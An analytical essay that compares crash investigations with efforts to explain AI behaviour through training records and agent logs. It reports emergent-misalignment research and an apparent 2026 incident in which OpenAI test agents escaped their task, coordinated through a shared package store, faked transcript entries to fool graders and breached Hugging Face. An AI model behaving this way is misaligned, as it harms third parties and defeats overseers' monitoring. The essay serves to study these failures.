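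Even in the Citigroup case, people agreed only about the trigger. It is much less clear why $1.4 billion of selling, spread over several countries, moved share prices in Stockholm so far. The British holiday may have left fewer buyers in the market, and other firms' programs may have joined the selling. People still argue about the same kinds of questions for the crash of 6 May 2010. There was little argument about them in 2022, presumably because the bank had already accepted the blame.

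The time each account took is a poor measure of how useful the records were. The British notices took two years because they were disciplinary findings about a bank's controls, not studies of why prices fell. The Treasury report took almost twice as long as the Flash Crash report, but five public bodies had to agree on its text. The SEC's 2015 note took less time than the Flash Crash report, but it covered and attempted less.

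The comparison suggests that a simple cause did more than a full record to make a crash easy to explain. Two order errors more than sixteen years apart were both easy to trace. The events with many contributing causes remained unresolved, even though the SEC's share-order data had clearly improved between 2010 and 2015.

But three cases can't support much more than a suspicion. The records, markets, investigators and causes all changed between events, so we can't isolate the effect of the records. The reasoning is also partly circular, because we call the 2022 cause simple only after someone found the error and admitted it. If another crash began with a typing error that the firm never noticed or reported, the table would probably list it as an event without an agreed cause, and better records might be what investigators needed to find the error.

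A large fall in US shares would be a fairer test of the CAT, especially if two groups analysed the data separately. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to do so, because the SEC's November proposal would let only authorised regulatory staff use the data, and only for regulatory purposes. Academics would then find an official account based on the CAT no easier to check than the CFTC's work on the E-mini.

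## Do complete training records explain how an AI system behaves?

After training a neural network, a developer can train it again without some of the data and compare the two results. Claims about what caused the crash lacked this kind of comparison. A training record can also be more complete than any record of a market.

### What a developer can record

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its adjustable values, called parameters, start out random. In each training step, software takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it (the loss) and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that loss. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of general text (pretraining), then on much smaller sets of examples to shape its behaviour (fine-tuning).

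A developer can record all the data and their order, the settings, the loss at each step, and the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. It can also save checkpoints, copies of the model at successive stages of training.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually full record of this kind in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, released a small language model with all its pretraining data, its training code and a checkpoint from every hundredth step. For each step, it also published a hash, which is a short code calculated from the model's state. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and see whether the hash matches.

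| | The market on 6 May 2010 | A fully recorded training run |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Every E-mini message, but only scattered records of share orders | Every batch of data, from which anyone with the code can recalculate every adjustment |
| Order of events | Uncertain between venues, because their clocks differed | Certain, because each step starts from the result of the last |
| The programs | Private to the trading firms | Every parameter available, but hard to interpret |
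| Period covered | A few hours of trading | The whole run, from random parameters to the finished model |
| Repeating it with one change | Impossible | Possible, but often expensive, and even an unchanged repeat may differ |
| Who can check | Regulators and a few academics | Usually only the developer |

The parameters of Gensyn's model are less useful than a trading program's code would have been. The large seller's program followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence, while any rules the model follows are spread across its 1.61 billion parameters.

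A bigger advantage of a training record is that it covers the selection process, which the market's records do not. An investigator can look for the checkpoint at which a habit first appeared and examine the data that came just before it. But a developer may train several versions and release only one, and the record of a single run does not include that selection.

A record of every adjustment to a model's parameters doesn't show what any one document contributed to the finished model. The document affected the parameters that every later step started from, so without it the later adjustments would have been different too. Deleting the large seller's orders from the E-mini's log raises the same problem, because other traders reacted to those orders. In training, though, an investigator can go back to the step before the document was used, leave it out and continue the calculation.

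### Running it again

Gensyn's engineers used this method to find a fault in their own training. After about 2,000 steps, the gradient, which guides each adjustment to the parameters, grew out of control in the first part of the model while the rest trained normally. The log showed when and where this happened, but not why. The engineers replaced possible causes one at a time, including the software that chose the data, but the fault remained until they replaced the layers that rounded their values to 8-bit whole numbers. They then changed how the rounding worked, and the gradient stayed stable.

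That fault was large enough to show up in any rerun. Smaller effects are harder to detect, because training a model twice in the same way usually produces two different models. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. It adds 0.4 to 100, rounds 100.4 to 100, adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, split long sums into thousands of parts and don't always combine them in the same order.

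In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), 1,000 repeats of one short training run produced 1,000 different sets of parameters. Such differences can affect behaviour. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of GPU can make very different predictions even when their overall accuracy is about the same. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that retraining a model from its original seed gave results only slightly more alike than training from new seeds.

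If a developer removes some data, retrains once and gets a better-behaved model, the improvement may be due to chance. To find out, the developer needs several runs with the data and several without. Gensyn avoided the problem by making every machine add numbers in the same fixed order, but its method takes about five times as much computing time as ordinary, well-optimised training.

An exact replay shows how one particular model came about, but not whether the same data would usually produce a model like it. Researchers can study that second question with *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection with ten runs from different seeds at each of five model sizes and 154 checkpoints per run. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models' predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply,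 then slowly became more alike again. The smaller models never completed that last stage, so an explanation of one small model's behaviour may not apply to another trained on the same data.

### A surprise from known data

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that surprised them even though they knew every example in their fine-tuning data. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw but didn't warn of it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered it by accident.

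The original study compared three sets of fine-tuning data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the sets, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates for insecure code.

| Data | Request | Answer | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary coding task | Code with a security flaw | 20% on eight selected questions, 6% on a set of 48 |
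| Secure | The same task | Secure code | Little or none |
| Educational | Asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | Little or none |

The 6% is probably the better guide to how common the behaviour was, because the researchers had fixed those 48 questions in advance.

The training record showed that the model had not copied its harmful opinions from the fine-tuning data, which contained only code. Fine-tuning on the secure set did not produce such opinions, so training on coding tasks was not enough to cause them. Training on insecure code was not enough either, because the educational set had the same answers as the insecure set and did not produce them. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model had learned something about intentions. A well-meaning assistant might write insecure code for a teacher, but not for a customer who hadn't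 asked for it.

The effect also depended on the starting model, so the fine-tuning data alone can't explain it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised in coding.

A later experiment weakened the educational comparison. Dubiński's team, which included several of the original authors, fine-tuned a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the educational data. It answered the standard questions almost faultlessly. When the researchers added that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes, as in the training data, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without this addition, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%. The researchers did not see the misbehaviour in GPT-4.1 until they asked questions that resembled the training data, and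 they would not have found it in a complete record of the training.

### Changing the data

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the effect was specific to code. They generated questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. In every field, training on incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, and training on correct ones did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

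They also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This counts against the idea that bad data simply wears away a model's safety training, since this version had none.

Other experiments kept the content of the training data but changed its presentation. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average, so presentation matters as well as meaning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) kept the original insecure code word for word but put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example. This reduced misalignment when the instruction was removed after training, presumably because the model no longer had to change its usual character to produce the bad code.

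Diluting the bad data also seemed to reduce misalignment, though in one study the result depended on the format of the answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared only once incorrect answers made up about a quarter of the health data or three-quarters of the code. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when they asked it to answer in a coding format, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

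The same problem affects attempts to repair a model. Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, almost eliminated misaligned answers. After Dubiński and colleagues gave a misaligned GPT-4o 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it still misbehaved about ten times as often when a question came in a coding format. The rate was only 0.41%, so the repair had mostly worked, but an ordinary test would have made it look complete.

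### Changing the model from inside

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature while the model is writing to steer its output.

Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. They steered the model with each one to find the ten that affected misalignment most. They called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better.

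One possible explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code without disclosing it, so fine-tuning on such code would make the model more likely to act like a villain in other tasks too.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening one of these features produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

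The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, though one might expect it to if such stories had created the features. Fine-tuning did reliably cause misalignment when a language model had first turned the same material into questions and answers. The form of the answers, or the wording that language models tend to use, must therefore matter too.

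Nadaf's experiment comes closest to a but-for test. He blocked a small group of persona features throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random group of the same size changed nothing. But blocking the persona features also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. The features may be necessary for learning that behaviour, so the test can't show that they make it spread. Nadaf also used a single model, and in his test of the original data, insecure code caused no more misalignment than the educational version.

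### Predictable in advance?

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's activations on each test question were to its activations on the fine-tuning requests. The more similar a question was to those requests, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the correlation between a question's distance from the requests and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. When they instead told models to act evil, they found no consistent pattern. They argue that a model that had switched to a general evil character should misbehave on distant questions too.

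Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how the model would answer particular questions afterwards.

Li and colleagues' result is better at predicting where misalignment will appear than whether it will appear. Their main measure uses only the requests in the training data, which are the same in the original secure and insecure sets. It would therefore give the same distances for both, although only the insecure set makes a model misaligned. The difference must come from the answers, and a persona could still be part of the explanation. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest a compromise, in which a model learns a bad persona that it adopts mainly in contexts resembling its training.

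In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) conclude that why the effects of narrow training spread so broadly "remains open". Researchers have tested the explanations on different data and models, so the results don't show which is right. The reported rates of misalignment also depend on the questions, the language model that judges the answers, and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned.

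To make results comparable, Domingues and colleagues used the same procedure to train eight models on each of thirteen harmful datasets. Twelve of the datasets had a harmless counterpart with the same requests, and models trained on those counterparts showed almost no misalignment. The effect is therefore real, though its size is hard to state. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment also misbehaved in different ways, so the effect may be more than one phenomenon.

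### How far reruns can take the explanation

Researchers have rerun experiments on emergent misalignment and settled questions that would have stayed open if the effect had happened only once, as the crash did. They know that it doesn't require code or prior safety training, and that the request can matter as much as the answer. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples also takes little enough compute to repeat. Dubiński and colleagues trained between three and ten copies of a model in many of their experiments, so they could separate most effects from chance. More experiments could resolve most of the remaining disagreements, for example by testing the rival explanations on the same models and data.

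Pretraining is much harder to repeat. To test directly whether the villain comes from stories in GPT-4o's pretraining data, developers would have to pretrain the model again without those stories, several times. *Pythia* (2023) trained each model in a set built for research only once, because training with 25 random seeds would have cost about $10 million. The largest of these models had 12 billion parameters, and the most advanced commercial models cost far more to train. Developers therefore rarely repeat such runs, and experiments on small models may not show what would happen in large ones.

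Outsiders also see little of the training record. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Only a few developers, such as those of Pythia and OLMo, also publish their training data and methods. Betley and colleagues knew all of their own fine-tuning data, but not GPT-4o's earlier training data. Vetter and colleagues could download the parameters of the models they studied, but had to search a substitute collection of web pages because the developers had not disclosed the real pretraining data.

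Wang and colleagues had better access because they worked for the company that made GPT-4o. They could study its activations and use part of its pretraining data, which helped them find the persona features. They still described their understanding of how those features affect behaviour as "limited", so missing records explain only some of the uncertainty.

Donaghy and colleagues go too far in claiming that their full record lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in a model. An auditor who repeated every step could prove that Gensyn had used the data it published and had not secretly added any, but could still fail to foresee what the model had learned from that data. Betley and colleagues did not foresee the emergent misalignment that their model developed after training on just 6,000 examples.

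Even that proof requires tradeoffs that few commercial developers are likely to accept. Exact replay made training so slow that Gensyn used only about a tenth as much text as the developers of a comparable OLMo model, and its model did worse on standard tests.

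## Do complete logs explain what groups of AI agents do?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next command. In training, each step follows from the one before it. Agents that run at the same time can also react to each other, much as the trading programs did in May 2010.

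A full log of one agent has four parts.

| Part of the log | What it holds | Nearest equivalent on 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The agent's instructions and everything its tools return | The data feeds each trading program received, which investigators mostly lacked |
| Written reasoning | Text the model writes before it acts, often called a chain of thought | Interviews with traders afterwards |
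| Tool calls | Each command and its result | Orders and trades |
| Messages | What the agent sends to other agents | Orders and prices, through which the programs affected one another |

This is much more than regulators had in 2010. The developer also has the model and can give it the same input again. But a model's output is usually partly random, so the same input can lead to a different message, and the agent that receives it may then act differently. After a few exchanges, a rerun of the group may have little in common with the log.

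*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes a case study of the Flash Crash adapted from Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). It concludes that trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. It warns that AI agents would have more flexible ways to do this and might even set off a crash strategically. The evidence on high-frequency traders does not support so firm a claim about 2010. The warning about flexibility is more persuasive, because AI agents can make plans together in words.

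### Finding the agent at fault

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the source of a failure in a full log. They collected 184 failed attempts by 127 teams of agents to answer difficult questions. A program assembled 126 of the teams, whose logs had at most ten steps. Engineers designed the other team by hand, and its logs had up to 130 steps. The agents took turns, so nobody had to work out the order of events.

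In the study, a mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. This is a generous but-for test, because it also corrects the later steps. Suppose one agent opens the wrong web page at step 3 and another gets a sum wrong at step 8. Correcting step 3 saves the task only if the second agent then gets its sum right. The definition seems to include that assumption, even if the real agent would have repeated its error.

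Three experts identified the decisive mistakes by reading the logs and checking web pages the agents had visited. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. The experts were unsure of 15 to 30% of their first judgements and discussed those cases until they agreed. The answer key therefore consists of their predictions about what would have happened, not the results of reruns.

The table shows how well OpenAI's GPT-4o matched that key, averaged over tests in which it was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question. The model was best at naming the agent when it saw the whole log at once, and best at naming the step when it read the log one step at a time.

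| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Name the agent, automatically assembled teams | 29% | 53% |
| Name the agent, hand-designed team | 12% | 54% |
| Name the step, automatically assembled teams | 19% | 20% |
| Name the step, hand-designed team | 4% | 8% |

In logs of 93 steps or more, the model almost never found the right step. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long reasoning before answering, were not consistently better. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher. Even GPT-4o did better with many failures at once, and correctly identified which agent in the hand-designed team made the most decisive mistakes.

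### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw, which it must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag to pass. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of their tasks were impossible.

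On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which peaked on 11 July. They used login credentials they had found on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to reach private data and code.

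On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, three outside researchers published their own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

#### Warning signs

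OpenAI had evidence of this behaviour long before the attack. Its agents had been leaving each other notes in the package store since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test.

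After an outage on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the package store. OpenAI fixed that weakness, replaced the store and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. As with Sarao's cancelled orders, the evidence had been recorded before anyone understood it.

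Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after the main attack began, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Neither company's records were enough to identify the attacker until staff compared them.

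The two reports came out 37 days later, while the official report on the Flash Crash took 147 days. But OpenAI already held most of the records, and the outside team investigated only part of the incident.

#### How complete were the logs?

Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the message board and the transcripts of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' written reasoning. To check how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for where an agent had sent each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Resets of the agents' computing environments had erased some of the rest, and some agents also communicated through other services.

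The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. As in 2010, knowing what each participant had done was not enough to put everyone's actions in order.

Some agents had also tampered with their transcripts. They expected an automated grader to read the transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The researchers found faked commands or results in about 7% of transcripts. All of these fakes were small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out having missed better ones. By contrast, the CME's record of Sarao's orders was accurate, even though the orders misled other traders.

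OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both reports can probably be right only if the graders and monitors use a different log from those transcripts.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. Even if each had only one million, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

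One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, though an unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The researchers noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

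### Was any one agent decisive?

Despite these problems, investigators established the main sequence of events. They know when the board began, which agent posted the first working Hugging Face credentials and how quickly others joined. Among 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part.

One of the largest changes came early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably shut them down, but they don't know what.

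The attack may not have depended on the agent that started the main board. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, and a few had independently found ways to fake commands before one method spread. This suggests that if one agent had not made a discovery, another probably would have.

If 50 agents each have a 10% chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one does is 99.5%. Without one of those agents, it is still 99.4%. A group like this may have no decisive agent of the kind that Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find. The shared package store is a better candidate for a but-for cause, because it was the agents' main route to each other and to the internet.

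### Testing what would have happened

OpenAI tried two ways of finding out what might have prevented the attack. In one, it ran some of the recorded transcripts through a system that reviews an agent's riskier commands before they take effect. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it checked.

This result is reliable only up to the first command the system would have blocked. After that, the agent would have received a refusal instead of the result in the log, and it might have tried something else. One agent did this in July when OpenAI's network controls blocked its internet access. Replaying a log therefore has the same limit as deleting the large seller's orders from the CME's messages.

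OpenAI also created a test that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its ExploitGym task. When OpenAI ran the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is much closer to the experiment that nobody could run on the market. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much each mattered.

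The model may also have been different from the one that led the attack. OpenAI shut that model down after the incident, and the outside researchers could not test it.

Making each agent a hundred times less likely to break out might not prevent an attack by a large group. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would otherwise have broken out, about ten still would, and one could be enough to post a method for the others. But the new instructions might also make the others less likely to use it. Testing that would require running many agents together, several times, with and without the new instructions.

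### Does written reasoning reveal the motive?

Investigators of the 2010 Flash Crash could see that a firm had stopped buying, but they had to ask the firm why. The AI agents, by contrast, gave reasons as they worked. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The reasoning also showed that the agents mistakenly believed a grader would check how they had obtained the flag, and this belief explains much of what happened. They had drawn that conclusion from a research paper on ExploitGym, but OpenAI was not using such a check. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. Without the reasoning, an investigator would see agents that already had the right answer attacking another company for no obvious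 purpose.

Even with the agents' reasoning available, the two reports describe the motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions, which is also how Fortune (2026) explained the attack in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about the grader.

To reach this conclusion, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 of them as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. So the disagreement may be partly about how to label the same reasoning.

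A model's written reasoning may also differ from what produces its behaviour. Here the agents wrote openly about deceiving the grader, so they were not just producing acceptable-looking reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, which may have helped, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looked acceptable might have revealed less.

OpenAI's figures provide an independent check on one reason the agents gave, that their tasks were impossible. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898) but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason longer were also more likely to take part. The two effects are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task will usually keep working longer and have more time to find the board. But this comparison across many copies of the same model is better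 evidence than any one agent's explanation.

#### Causes the agents did not mention

An agent's reasoning can be accurate and still leave out an important cause. The agent that started the main board wrote as if the idea of leaving messages had just occurred to it. But according to OpenAI, the research model had been trained while agents were using an earlier message board in the package store. Training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea more likely to occur in July.

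The rewards came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens behaviour that scores well. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI reviewed reasoning from past training and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that helped produce the research model. In one run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also rose sharply.

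These trends are evidence that training encouraged the behaviour, but they don't show how much training contributed to the attack. To measure that, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without those rewards and test the resulting models in groups. The trends also make it harder to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario", because agents had been improvising message boards for two months, though the exact combination of events may have been rare.

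METR has called for independent investigations into causes of this kind. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine which training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's agreement with the outside researchers did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so they could not investigate whether the agents had learned in training to cooperate in this way.
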